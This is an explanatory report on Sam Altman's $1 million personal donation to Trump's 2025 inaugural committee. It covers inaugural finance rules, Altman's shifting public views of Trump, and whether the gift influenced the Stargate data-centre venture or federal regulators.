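# Sam Altman's $1 million donation to Trump's 2025 inaugural fund

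## What did Altman give, and what is an inaugural fund?

In December 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave $1 million of his own money to the committee that paid for Donald Trump's second inauguration. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and is one of the frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable general AI models. Trump had won the presidential election five weeks earlier and would take office on 20 January 2025. The gift attracted comment partly because Altman had publicly opposed Trump in 2016, and partly because he stood beside Trump at the White House the day after the inauguration to announce Stargate, a data-centre venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and other partners with a stated aim of investing $500 billion.

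### The entry in the donor list

An inaugural committee, which the press often calls an inaugural fund, is the private nonprofit that raises and spends donations for the events around a president's swearing-in. It reports its donors on Form 13 to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that administers campaign finance law. The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee's *Report of Donations Accepted* (2025), the amended version of that form filed on 31 July 2025, lists a $1,000,000 donation from Samuel Harris Altman, received on 13 December 2024. His running total is also $1,000,000, so he made only one donation.

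The public learned of the planned donation that same Friday. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that Altman was planning a personal donation, according to the Associated Press' *Sam Altman says Trump will 'lead our country into the age of AI'* (2024), and the company told NPR's *Tech moguls Altman, Bezos and Zuckerberg donate to Trump's inauguration fund* the same. In a one-sentence statement, Altman said that "President Trump will lead our country into the age of AI" and that he was "eager to support his efforts to ensure America stays ahead". He did not mention OpenAI or any policy he wanted.

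Meta, the owner of Facebook, had announced a $1 million gift the day before, and Amazon had promised the same amount that week. The committee received Amazon's gift on 23 December. Unlike the two companies, Altman gave as an individual.

Some coverage treated Altman's personal donation as OpenAI's. Fortune ran the Associated Press story under a headline that had OpenAI giving the money, although the story's first sentence describes a personal donation. ABC News ran the same story under an accurate headline, *OpenAI's Altman will donate $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund*. GZERO Media's *Graphic Truth*, a feature on corporate donors, also counted OpenAI among the companies that had given at least $1 million.

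The error matters because a company gift spends the company's money, requires approval from someone with authority over that money, and puts the company's name on the public list. The law firm Wiley explains in *Contributing to Inaugurals Transitions or Candidate Debt Retirement* that registered federal lobbyists and the firms that employ them must also report inaugural donations separately under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. A chief executive who is not a registered lobbyist has no such duty. Form 13 has no box for a donor's employer, so anyone who searched the list for OpenAI would miss Altman's entry.

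Altman gave his own money, but the gift was not a purely private matter. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed it to the press, and Altman explained it by referring to AI, which is the company's business.

### How an inaugural committee works

The president-elect appoints the inaugural committee. Trump's registered with the FEC on 15 November 2024, ten days after the election. A joint committee of Congress, not the inaugural committee, plans and finances the swearing-in at the Capitol and the lunch that follows. According to the FEC's *Funding inaugural committee activities*, any other public money Congress appropriates covers only municipal services. The inaugural committee's donors pay for the rest: the opening ceremonies, the parade, the galas and the balls.

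Under the U.S. Code's *36 USC 510*, a body counts as the Inaugural Committee only if it agrees to disclose its donors and refuse money from foreign nationals. Within 90 days of the ceremony, the committee must give the FEC the name and address of everyone whose gifts total $200 or more, with the date and amount of each gift. Gifts can be any size, and corporations and labour unions may give as freely as individuals, according to the FEC's *Inaugural committee reports*. The committee does not have to tell the FEC how it spends the money.

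A president-elect may set stricter rules. Holman writes in *Ahead of Monday's FEC Disclosures* that Barack Obama's 2009 committee refused gifts from corporations and lobbyists and capped individual gifts at $50,000. That cap is a twentieth of what Altman gave. Holman works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules, and is as critical of Obama as of others, noting that almost 80% of the contributions the 2009 committee disclosed came through 211 "bundlers", people who collect gifts from others. Trump set no limits of his own in 2017 or 2025.

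These rules are loose compared with those for the two better-known ways to support an American politician with money, which are contributing to the candidate's campaign and giving to a super PAC. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

| | Candidate's campaign | Super PAC | Inaugural committee |
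|---|---|---|---|
| Most that one person could give in 2024 | $3,300 per election | No limit | No limit |
| Money from corporations | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| Money from foreign nationals | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Relation to the politician | The candidate runs it | No coordination with the candidate | The president-elect appoints it |
| Itemised spending reports to the FEC | Yes | Yes | No |

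Altman's $1 million was about 300 times what he could have given Trump's campaign for the general election. A super PAC could have accepted the whole sum, but it would have had to operate independently of Trump and publicly report how it spent the money. Like a super PAC, the inaugural committee can accept donations of any size, but it has a direct tie to the person about to take office.

Inaugural donations also differ from campaign donations in that they go to someone who has already won. Altman's December 2024 donation could not affect who became president. Such a gift can plausibly buy goodwill or access, meaning a chance to be heard by officials, not a favourable decision. Even Holman, who thinks the whole system is corrupting, concedes that access may not always turn into favours.

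### What the committee offered for $1 million

Access was openly on sale. The committee sent donors an outline of benefits in five tiers, which The Hill's *Trump team outlines inauguration benefits for donors* describes. Anyone who gave $1 million, or raised $2 million from others, would get six tickets to a run of events from 18 to 20 January:

- a "victory rally" and a reception with Trump's choices for the Cabinet;
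- a dinner with the vice president-elect, JD Vance, and Usha Vance;
- an interfaith Sunday service with Donald and Melania Trump;
- a candlelight dinner with the Trumps on the eve of the swearing-in;
- the black-tie Starlight Ball on the Monday night.

Donors who gave less than $1 million missed surprisingly little. Those who gave $500,000 got four tickets, two fewer than $1 million donors, and those who gave $250,000 got two. Both groups could attend everything except the dinner with Vance. Donors of $100,000 also missed the candlelight dinner, and donors of $50,000 missed both dinners and the Sunday service.

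Salon (2025) calculated that this access cost twice as much as in 2017, when $500,000 would have bought a dinner with Trump and his first running mate, Mike Pence. The comparison is fair for the full package, but less so for a seat near Trump himself, which was available for $250,000 according to The Hill.

Smith (2025) reports in *Trump's inauguration is reportedly sold out of VIP tickets* that by early January, fundraisers were telling prospective donors that certain events had no seats left, and that some people who had given more than $1 million were on waiting lists or might get no VIP tickets. The committee kept accepting money, and some donors gave millions without expecting a seat at any event. This fits better with the idea that donors wanted Trump to know they had given, or did not want him to notice that they hadn't, than with the view that they were simply buying tickets.

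Altman's money arrived nearly four weeks before those reports, so he was probably ahead of the queue. Form 13 records donations but has no field for what donors received, so it doesn't show whether he used the tickets.

### How large the fund was, and Altman's share of it

The committee filed its first report on 20 April 2025, the legal deadline. It had raised nearly $245.3 million and refunded a little more than $6 million, leaving $239 million, according to Schouten, Wright and Matthews in *Donald Trump raised nearly $240 million for his inauguration*. The amended report in July raised the figures slightly, to $246.8 million accepted and $6.2 million refunded, for a net $240.6 million. A later summary on the FEC's *TRUMP VANCE INAUGURAL COMMITTEE, INC* page, covering the period to 19 July 2025, lists $247.7 million accepted. Published totals differ mostly because writers used different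 filings, and because some gave the amount before refunds and others the amount after.

Altman's $1 million was about 0.4% of the fund's total, whether measured against the $246.8 million accepted (0.41%) or the net figure (0.42%).

Altman was one of about 140 people and companies that gave at least $1 million, according to The New York Times' *Trump raised $239 million for inauguration, more than doubling his own record*. Together, those gifts made up about 60% of the money. The poultry company Pilgrim's Pride gave the most, $5 million. The cryptocurrency firm Ripple gave nearly as much, and the financier Warren Stephens gave $4 million on the day Trump named him as his choice for ambassador to Britain. Other individuals who gave $1 million in their own names included the hedge fund manager Paul Singer and Miriam Adelson, a longtime backer of Trump. The committee had aimed to raise $150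 million and would easily have passed that without Altman, so if his gift mattered to anyone in Trump's circle, it was presumably because of who he was.

Earlier inaugural committees raised far less. Trump's first raised $106.8 million in 2017 and Joe Biden's raised $61.8 million in 2021, according to the FEC filings that Quartz cites. The net total for 2025 was about two and a quarter times the previous record and nearly four times Biden's total. The comparison with Biden exaggerates the change somewhat, because the pandemic had shrunk the 2021 festivities. Obama's first inauguration is a better guide to how much money such events need. It had ten official balls, compared with three at Trump's in 2025. It also had an expanded parade and a concert at the Lincoln Memorial. Steve Kerrigan, who oversaw Obama's inaugural committees, told Schouten and colleagues that roughly $54 million had covered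 that inauguration adequately.

Although accounts conflict, FEC filings show that Biden's inaugural committee took money from technology companies, which makes the gifts of December 2024 look less novel. The Hill's *Biden inaugural committee raised $62M with big sums from billionaires, corporations* cites disclosures of $1 million from Uber and more than $337,000 from Google. Quartz also reports $1 million from the chipmaker Qualcomm, and NPR puts Amazon's contribution at $276,000.

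Part of the confusion may come from gifts in kind. Google and Microsoft were both on the donor list that Biden's committee released before the inauguration, Bloomberg (2021) reported, but the list had no amounts. According to The Western Journal's *Donors for Biden Inaugural Committee Revealed*, a Google spokesman said the company was listed because it had provided free online security. The law treats "anything of value" as a donation, so a free service can appear in a filing as a dollar amount. Trump's 2025 form, for example, lists $100,000 of lodging from Airbnb. Technology companies were therefore already giving to inaugurations before 2025, but some gave more that year. Amazon gave $58,000 to Trump's first inauguration and $1 million to his second.

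### Where the money went

Inaugural committees customarily give unspent money to charity, as Morris (2017) noted in Fortune, but no law requires them to. The public learns about a committee's spending mainly from its tax return, which is much less detailed than a campaign's reports and appears long after the inauguration.

New Hampshire Public Radio's *Trump's Inauguration* (2018) reported from the tax return of Trump's first inaugural committee that it spent almost all of its $107 million on events smaller than those of earlier years. Campaign Legal Center's *$26 Million Payment Shows Importance of Presidential Inaugural Committees Disclosing Their Donors* reported that the committee paid $26 million to a new firm run by an associate of the Trump family and gave $5 million to charity. The attorney general of Washington, DC, later alleged that the committee had overpaid for space at Trump's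 own hotel. The committee and the Trump Organization settled for $750,000 and denied wrongdoing.

Unlike the first committee, Trump's second inaugural committee could not spend all the money it had. On 1 December 2026, the watchdog group CREW published the committee's tax return for 2025. The committee had raised $245 million, spent $76 million on the inaugural events and held $169 million at the end of the year, according to Diario Sabemos' *El misterio del destino final de los 169 millones de la investidura* (2026). The surplus alone was more than one and a half times what Trump raised in 2017.

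Trump's allies indicated in 2025 that leftover money would go mainly to the nonprofit that will build his presidential library. Scripps News' *Trump's Presidential Library foundation amasses $57.6 million* (November 2026) reported that the foundation had collected that sum partly from legal settlements with media and technology companies. A bill from Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, would require inaugural committees to disclose whom they pay and give any surplus to charity, but earlier attempts to change the law failed.

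The committee pooled its donations, so nobody can trace what happened to Altman's in particular. In proportion to the committee's overall spending, about $310,000 of his $1 million went on the inauguration, and the other $690,000 was still in the committee's accounts at the end of 2025.

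## How did the gift fit with what Altman had said about Trump?

Most of what Altman had published about Trump was hostile when he gave the money. He had stayed neutral in the 2024 election, but he did not say he had changed his mind about Trump until about six weeks after the gift, the day after the two men announced Stargate.

### The June 2016 essay

In 2016 Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups and coaches their founders. That June, when Trump was close to becoming the Republican nominee, Altman published a blog essay that Mic's *A Tech Luminary Nails Why You Should Speak Out Against Trump* reprinted in full. He began by conceding that Trump "is right about some big things", which he expected people in his world to dislike. He agreed that the system was failing many Americans, that the economy was growing too slowly, that the country was "drowning in political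 correctness", and that broken campaign finance laws had produced a class of ineffective career politicians. He thought Trump might even be right to doubt free trade.

Altman and Trump disagreed about the remedy. Altman wrote that Trump had no serious plan to restore growth, and in particular no plan for major investment in research and technology. He argued that without growth, Americans would keep fighting over a fixed amount of wealth and the United States would lose its place as the most powerful country. He thought Trump stirred up hatred of outsiders to distract people from his lack of a plan.

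Altman thought the way Trump was wrong was more dangerous than his proposals, and called him "irresponsible in the way dictators are". As evidence, he cited Trump's complaint that a judge of Mexican descent was biased against him, his call to ban Muslims from entering the country, and his description of supporters who had beaten a homeless Hispanic man as "very passionate". Altman wrote that it was "chilling to watch Trump in action" for anyone who knew the history of Germany in the 1930s. He also accused Trump of telling a "Big Lie" that keeping America safe from outsiders would make it great. The term, which he traced to Hitler, means a falsehood so large and so often repeated that people come to believe it.

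Journalists have since written that Altman compared Trump to Hitler. That is roughly right, but the comparison was limited to propaganda and how easily people in hard times learn to hate outsiders. Altman used the phrase "Big Lie" about both Trump and Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate. He said Clinton's was that America had no big problem.

At the end of the essay, Altman considered whether a businessman should write such things. He accepted that he might hurt Y Combinator, and he understood why others in the industry were saying little. He wrote that it is reasonable for business people to stay publicly neutral in an ordinary election, but that this one was not ordinary. He urged everyone to speak up, especially the Republican politicians who had endorsed Trump.

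The complaint about campaign finance looks awkward beside a $1 million gift to a fund with no contribution limit. But the gift doesn't contradict it, since the essay didn't mention inaugural committees or specify which laws were broken, and people can use a system they want to reform. The argument about neutrality is harder to reconcile with what Altman did later.

### From opposition to neutrality

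That autumn Altman endorsed Clinton in his blog post *The 2016 Election*. He had never endorsed a presidential candidate before. He called Trump "an unprecedented threat to America" and "erratic, abusive, and prone to fits of rage", and predicted that his presidency would be a disaster for the economy. Altman wrote that the danger to women, minorities and immigrants was enough by itself to disqualify Trump. He made similar attacks on Twitter. Fortune (2016) reported that Altman posted "i'd like to wake up now please" on election night as Trump pulled ahead.

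In the endorsement, Altman also defended a Trump supporter, the investor Peter Thiel, who was a part-time partner at Y Combinator. Some people wanted the firm to drop Thiel. Altman thought Thiel was "completely wrong" but refused to fire anyone for backing a major party's nominee. He added that Y Combinator would have dropped Thiel if Thiel himself had said some of the things Trump said. Business Insider reported that Thiel and Y Combinator stopped working together in 2017 and that neither said why.

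Altman kept up his opposition after Trump took office. In January 2017, the day after Trump signed an order restricting entry from several mainly Muslim countries, Altman called it "tantamount to a Muslim ban" and asked the chief executives of tech companies to object "clearly and unequivocally", despite some business risk. He wrote that people involved in the administration would have to explain for the rest of their lives why they had been "complicit in this". He also advised readers to write down which action by Trump would cross a line for them, because gradual escalation can shift people's sense of what is acceptable. That spring, in *Tech Workers' Values*, Altman, Cleaver and Krisiloff urged employees to define the values they wanted their companies to uphold and invited them to a meeting.

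Meanwhile, Altman interviewed 100 Trump voters to try to understand them, online and in places that included Texas, conservative parts of California and his home state of Missouri. CNN's *Tech execs try listening tours of Trump voters* (2017) quotes him describing Silicon Valley's reaction to the plan as "pretty bad", with people telling him that Trump's supporters were racists beyond help. He liked something about all but three of the people he met, and was surprised by how many were Muslim, Mexican, Black or female. Many opposed immigration, and he noticed that they worried more about culture and safety than about money. But he most wanted to learn what would persuade them not to vote for Trump again. Their answers included a war, proof of the allegations about Russia, and a moderate alternative.

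According to Axios' *What Y Combinator chief thinks of Trump, AI and startups* (2017), Altman was still criticising Trump in December 2017 but gave him credit for one point, that the tech industry was partly responsible for so many Americans feeling left behind.

After Trump lost the 2020 election, Altman publicly thanked Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who had spent money to defeat Trump, and wrote that Trump would probably "still be in office without his efforts", according to Silicon Canals. In 2023 Altman gave $200,000 to the Biden Victory Fund, which raised money for both Joe Biden's re-election campaign and the Democratic Party and could therefore accept far larger donations than the campaign alone.

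Altman already had complaints about Biden. According to a July 2025 Wall Street Journal account, republished by To Vima, he warned contacts in government that Biden's pandemic stimulus would cause inflation and add to the national debt. He thought the roughly $50 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act, a law to bring chip-making back to America, was laughably small. Biden's limits on chip exports also thwarted his plans to build AI infrastructure in the Middle East. The Journal relied on interviews with officials, executives, lobbyists and donors, and by then people close to Altman had reason to stress that he had long doubted the Democrats. But the complaints are specific and fit what he was trying to build.

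Altman did not donate to or endorse either candidate in 2024. In July, after a gunman tried to kill Trump, Fortune (2024) quoted Altman praising most Democrats for their "grace" in responding. His comment was about political violence and is weak evidence of his opinion of Trump.

Altman's neutrality in the 2024 election reveals more about his view of Trump than the gift does. In 2016 he had said that business people could reasonably stay neutral in an ordinary election but not when Trump was running. Trump was running again, so either Altman no longer thought him an exceptional danger, or he still did and had decided not to act on it.

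### What he said after the gift

In his December 2024 statement, Altman talked about AI and did not mention his earlier criticism of Trump. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Altman was willing to work with the new administration at a "pivotal moment for AI and American innovation", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman now backs Donald Trump*. The spokesperson gave a reason for Altman to cooperate with Trump but did not claim that his opinion of Trump had changed.

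On 22 January 2025, Altman wrote on X that watching Trump "more carefully recently has really changed my perspective on him". He wished he had done more of his own thinking, and said that he "definitely fell in the npc trap". An NPC, or non-player character, is a video game character controlled by the software. As an insult, it means someone who repeats the opinions of those around them. Altman said he wouldn't agree with Trump on everything but thought Trump would be "incredible for the country in many ways". The Advocate pointed out that he did not name any action or policy that had changed his mind.

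Altman wrote the post during a quarrel with Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI with him and become a close ally of Trump. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman has 'changed his perspective' on Trump*, describes how Musk attacked the financing of Stargate and then dug up Altman's old posts against Trump, including the one praising Hoffman. Altman was therefore answering an opponent who was showing Trump and his supporters what Altman used to say about him.

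His explanation also fits poorly with his record. In his 2016 essay, he gave his reasons at length and opened with a view he knew his peers would dislike. He kept Thiel when others wanted him gone, and he interviewed Trump voters when people in Silicon Valley told him not to bother. He may have been wrong about Trump, but he had plainly thought about him. In the post, he dismissed his earlier view as borrowed without answering his own arguments for it.

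In February Altman was more specific about policy, telling The Times Tech Podcast that the new administration was a "breath of fresh air" for the industry and that Biden's had been unfriendly to tech and business. He spoke of "huge excitement" about building in the United States and hoped the country could get good at making semiconductors again (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman credits Trump for 'vibe shift' in Silicon Valley*).

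Altman broke with the Democrats in another post on X on 4 July 2025. He said he believed in "techno-capitalism", by which he meant encouraging people to make a lot of money and then finding ways to spread the wealth widely. He said the Democratic Party had seemed reasonably aligned with that when he was 20, was "losing the plot" when he was 30, and had since moved somewhere else entirely, which left him "politically homeless". He added that he would rather hear how candidates would give everyone what billionaires have than how they would eliminate billionaires. Fortune (2025) took this as a reference to Zohran Mamdani, then running for mayor of New York, who had just said that billionaires should not exist.

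The dates in that story are odd. Altman turned 30 in 2015, so by his account he endorsed Clinton after the Democrats had begun to lose the plot, and gave Biden $200,000 eight years into the decline. People do support parties that disappoint them, especially against an opponent they fear, and his post didn't mention how much he had feared Trump. He did not join the Republicans, but the Journal reported that he had told people he could see himself voting for them at the next election. He told associates that he regretted his harsh criticism of Trump.

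Since then he has mixed praise with criticism. In January 2026, after a second fatal shooting during an operation run by the federal agency Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in Minneapolis, he told OpenAI's staff in a message that "what's happening with ICE is going too far", Munis (2026) reported. He also called Trump "a very strong leader" and hoped that he would "rise to this moment and unite the country", according to The Blaze. In 2017 he had wanted chief executives to object publicly to Trump's immigration policy, but this message was internal and became public because The New York Times obtained it.

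MS Now reported that Altman asked for and got a private meeting with Trump at the Republican convention that September, where they discussed AI's growing power. Reuters relayed the story but could not immediately verify it (*Trump privately met with OpenAI's Altman at GOP convention, MS Now reports*, 2026). Within days, Altman said publicly that OpenAI would welcome a slower pace of AI development, while Trump played down the need for checks (ABC News, *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk*, 2026). In October, Altman called Trump's AI accord "much better than nothing" but said more would be needed (Stan, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*, 2026).

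On the night of the November 2026 midterms, which the Democrats won easily, Altman posted that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence". *Sam Altman Makes Weird Tweet After Bruising Midterm Results* (Tangermann, 2026) describes this as an early attempt to reach out to the Democrats. The timing gives that reading some support, but the lines Tangermann quotes mention neither party, and Altman had been calling for caution since September.

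### Three explanations, tested against the dates

Altman may have sincerely changed his mind about Trump. He may have been serving OpenAI's commercial needs, or seeking protection from Musk, who was suing the company and ran a rival, xAI. All three could be true, but they differ in what we would expect to see and when.

Some evidence that Altman's change of view was sincere dates from before he had much to gain. He agreed with part of Trump's diagnosis in 2016, and his reported complaints about Democratic economic policy go back to the start of Biden's term. He may also have had a good reason to change his view of Trump's policies. In 2016 he faulted Trump for having no plan to invest in technology, but by July 2024 Trump's platform included building AI infrastructure. This accounts only for his economic objections, though. His more serious objections concerned Trump's character, respect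 for the Constitution and treatment of minorities. Altman has not explained why he stopped holding them, and his message about ICE suggests that he may still hold them in part.

Commercial need fits more of the timeline. As president of Y Combinator, Altman could criticise a president at modest risk. By 2024 he was running a company that wanted enormous data centres, and the federal government had a large say over the permits, energy and chip exports they required. OpenAI began courting Trump that spring as part of its outreach to both parties. Altman backed neither candidate, then gave to Trump's inaugural fund within weeks of the election. One would expect this from a chief executive who needed the next president's help, whoever won.

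This explanation is weak because it can be made to fit almost anything Altman does. Even his criticism of ICE, despite the apparent commercial risk, could have helped OpenAI keep its staff, since many employees welcomed the message. Altman had written in 2017 that employees have a lot of leverage over tech companies.

Pressure from Musk best explains Altman's January post, which came straight after Musk had publicised Altman's old remarks. It may also help to explain the gift. Musk's influence kept Altman away from Trump's Florida club when other tech executives visited after the election, but Musk could not easily block a friendly gesture like a donation. Still, protection from Musk seems unlikely to have been the main motive. OpenAI had approached Trump months before the election, when Musk was not yet constantly at Trump's side. Altman should also have had less need to court Trump after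 Musk and Trump fell out in June 2025. Yet two weeks later he dined with Trump and his top donors in New Jersey, and within about a month he had publicly left the Democrats.

OpenAI's needs probably explain most of the timing, and Musk probably explains the tone and timing of the January post. Altman could also have sincerely changed his mind about Trump's economic policy. He seems to believe that what OpenAI needs is good for the country, so conviction and self-interest would have led him to the same position.

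### The charge of opportunism

Critics emphasize that Altman said he had changed his mind about Trump only after giving the money and appearing with him to announce Stargate. Silicon Canals contrasts how Altman once invoked Hitler with how he later blamed his old views on a failure to think for himself. An article in Tech Policy Press accuses tech leaders of heaping praise on Trump while going along with authoritarian policies, and links this to wider allegations that Altman is untrustworthy. The Information also saw calculation in his return to fundraising for a Democrat in 2025, as the midterms approached.

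The order of events supports part of this. Altman declared his new opinion when it was most useful to him, and nobody can check when he formed it. That does not prove his change of mind was insincere, because people often change their minds before they say so, and "recently" is vague enough to cover December. The broader allegations about his honesty add little, because if he was insincere about Trump at some point, they don't show whether that was in 2016 or 2025.

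Altman's defenders can reply that he never rejected everything Trump stood for. In his 2016 essay, he agreed with much of Trump's diagnosis of the country's problems, and at the time he also argued against shunning Trump's supporters. His defenders can also argue that the head of a major company has to deal with whoever is president, and that working with Trump after voters had elected him a second time did not amount to endorsing him.

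This is a reasonable defence of the gift and of the spokesperson's explanation in December. It works less well for Altman's January prediction that Trump would be "incredible for the country", which went beyond cooperation. It also conflicts with the standard he set in 2017, when he asked chief executives to accept business risk and object in public. In his later statements about Trump, Altman does not explain why he gave up that standard.

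## Did the gift help bring about Stargate or favourable policy?

On 17 January 2025, three days before the inauguration, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Michael Bennet published letters to the chief executives of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Uber. They suspected the companies of using gifts to the inaugural fund to avoid scrutiny and "buy favor", according to *Warren, Bennet Question Big Tech CEOs on Million-Dollar Gifts* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Federal regulators were investigating or suing all seven companies. OpenAI faced two open investigations, one by the Federal Trade Commission into harm to consumers and one by the Securities and Exchange Commission into whether the company had misled investors.

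Altman posted the letter on X with two replies. He wrote that it was "funny" he had never received one for giving to Democrats, and that he was "confused" by the questions because his company had not made a decision. The Hill's *Sam Altman claps back at Senate inquiry into Trump inaugural fund donation* lists the senators' questions. In some, the senators wrongly assumed a company gift, but they also asked why he had given, whether OpenAI's board knew of his plans and whether company officials had talked to Trump's transition team. He could have answered those questions about a personal gift. He does not seem to have published a fuller answer.

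His point about Democrats has some merit. The FTC and SEC investigations both began in 2023, the year he gave $200,000 towards Biden's re-election, so he had a similar conflict of interest then. The timing also suggests that giving to a president's side did not keep regulators away.

### What became of the investigations

The FTC investigated whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law by scraping public data and publishing false information, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023). The SEC sent its subpoena in December 2023, according to TheWrap's *Regulators Probe Whether OpenAI CEO Shuffle Misled Investors*. The month before, OpenAI's board had fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and reinstated him days later. OODA Loop reported that some people familiar with the SEC's investigation thought it was a predictable response to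 the board's statement, and that one said the agency had not identified any misleading statement by Altman.

Neither agency seems to have announced an outcome. The advocacy group Public Citizen tracks federal cases that Trump inherited from Biden. Its January 2026 report, *Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, lists companies with ties to the administration whose cases regulators had dropped, frozen or weakened. OpenAI is not on the list. The tracker relies on public information, so it could miss a case that an agency closed quietly, as the SEC often does.

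OpenAI faced new federal and state scrutiny after the gift. In September 2025 the FTC, by then under Trump, opened an inquiry into chatbots. An FTC commissioner's statement discusses a boy named Adam, whom a chatbot had allegedly encouraged to kill himself. In 2026 several states subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users, Condon reported for the Associated Press. Trump does not control state investigations, but he has a good deal of influence over the FTC, and the gift did not stop it from including OpenAI in its inquiry.

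### The road to Stargate

Altman first described Stargate to OpenAI's board in 2023, according to a February 2025 Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. He wanted far more computing power and asked Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, to invest more than $100 billion. Microsoft balked after the board briefly fired Altman. In April 2024, eight months before the gift, The Information reported that Microsoft was in talks about a $100 billion computing cluster called Stargate (Meyer, 2025, *Elon Musk fumes as Trump’s Stargate AI announcement elevates arch-rival Sam Altman*).

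Altman found other partners. After Musk's company xAI pulled out of a data-centre project that Oracle was working on in Texas, OpenAI took it over, and it became the foundation of Stargate. SoftBank, the Japanese conglomerate run by Masayoshi Son, also joined. Son and Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, had both known Trump for years.

OpenAI executives had their own meeting with Trump in June 2024 at a Las Vegas hotel, where they showed him Sora, a video generator the company had not yet released. They argued that, to beat China, the government should invest in AI infrastructure and set aside local regulations and environmental reviews. A couple of days later, Trump told the podcaster Logan Paul that AI needed enormous amounts of electricity and that environmental officials were holding the country back, according to the Journal's July 2025 article in To Vima. The timing suggests that the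 pitch had some effect, although Trump already disliked environmental reviews.

After Trump won, Musk was at his side, and people close to Trump became wary of passing on Altman's messages. Altman tried several ways to get around Musk. He approved a partnership with Anduril, a defence company co-founded by the Trump supporter Palmer Luckey. He also unsuccessfully sought an investment from 1789 Capital, which Donald Trump Jr. had just joined. At his advisers' suggestion, he met Trump's allies in Palm Beach but away from Trump's club.

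One of them was Howard Lutnick, who co-led the transition and would become commerce secretary. The Journal's two articles describe their dealings differently, though both accounts could be true of the same meeting. In February, it reported that Altman offered Lutnick billions of dollars of data-centre investment as a potential signature project for Trump. In July, it reported that the meeting was tense and that Lutnick yelled at Altman for being a leftist.

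OpenAI also hired Chris LaCivita, an adviser to Trump's 2024 campaign, and the lobbyist Jeff Miller, who introduced the company to people in Trump's circle. Miller also raised money for the inaugural fund as the inauguration's finance chair, according to Public Citizen. His role is the closest documented link between the gift and OpenAI's efforts to court Trump. The Journal does not date the hiring or report that Miller asked Altman to give.

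Altman's donation arrived on 13 December. That month Son stood beside Trump and Lutnick and pledged to invest $100 billion in American infrastructure. The pledge was in effect a preview of Stargate, but Son left out the details, so Musk still did not know that OpenAI was involved.

On 16 January, the day before the senators published their letters, Ellison helped arrange a call between Altman and Trump. It lasted 25 minutes, according to *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump* (Kang and Metz, 2025). Altman told Trump that during his presidency the industry would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human intelligence. He also said that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centres. Trump, a former property developer, asked many questions about construction.

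At the inauguration, Altman sat in an overflow room while Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg sat on the stage. Altman told others that he wanted to avoid a public run-in with Musk, according to the February article in To Vima. The July article in To Vima attributes his absence from the stage to Musk's closeness to Trump, and says the $1 million got Altman a ticket but not a seat there. The ticket is the only benefit either article attributes to the gift. Amazon and Meta had given the same amount, so the size of the donation did not determine the seating.

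The next day Altman, Son and Ellison explained their plans to Trump more fully at the White House. Trump liked the $500 billion figure and wanted to go ahead with the announcement. Kang and Metz report that Altman and his partners had timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit in his first days in office. In front of reporters, Altman told Trump that the partners could not do it without him.

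Musk learned of the deal from television. He wrote on X that the investors did not have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that Musk was wrong and invited him to visit the first site, which was already under way. When a reporter asked whether the criticism bothered him, Trump said it didn't, because Musk "hates one of the people in the deal". Trump's press secretary also defended the investors, according to *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk’s criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later failed because a jury found that he had filed it too late (Fortune, 2026).

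### Who paid, and what got built

The money announced for Stargate was private. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from the United Arab Emirates, were to put in $100 billion at first. The government provided a venue for the announcement, the president's endorsement and the prospect of easier permits. Meyer found it unclear what part Trump's team had played in forming the venture. He also pointed out that Biden, in one of his last acts as president, had ordered federal agencies to find public land for AI data centres.

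Musk was partly right about the funding. To Vima reported in February that key investors had not settled their commitments when Trump announced the $500 billion. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's assurance to Trump that the first $100 billion was a completed deal.

Eighteen months later, the venture still faced serious risks and had yet to show that it could build working infrastructure on that scale, according to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026). Building has continued since. In August 2026 the campus in Abilene, Texas, led the state's $89.5 billion of active data-centre construction, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. That month OpenAI also leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI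 Stargate New Mexico* projects that a site under construction in New Mexico will have computing power equal to about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028. Oracle said in November that it had all the financing it needed for its current round of building for OpenAI, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

### Did the gift make a difference?

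Stargate almost certainly did not depend on the gift. Altman had conceived it by 2023, and work was under way in Texas before Trump took office. The gift could at most have affected Trump's willingness to endorse the project, and he already had ample reason to endorse it because the partners were offering him a very large investment to announce on his second day in office, at no stated cost to the government.

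The people who brought Altman and Trump together are also well documented. Ellison vouched for Altman and helped broker the call. Son had already publicly pledged money, and lobbyists made introductions. Kang and Metz add that Altman drew on his relationship with Doug Burgum, who became Trump's interior secretary. OpenAI spent seven times as much on lobbying in 2024 as in 2023.

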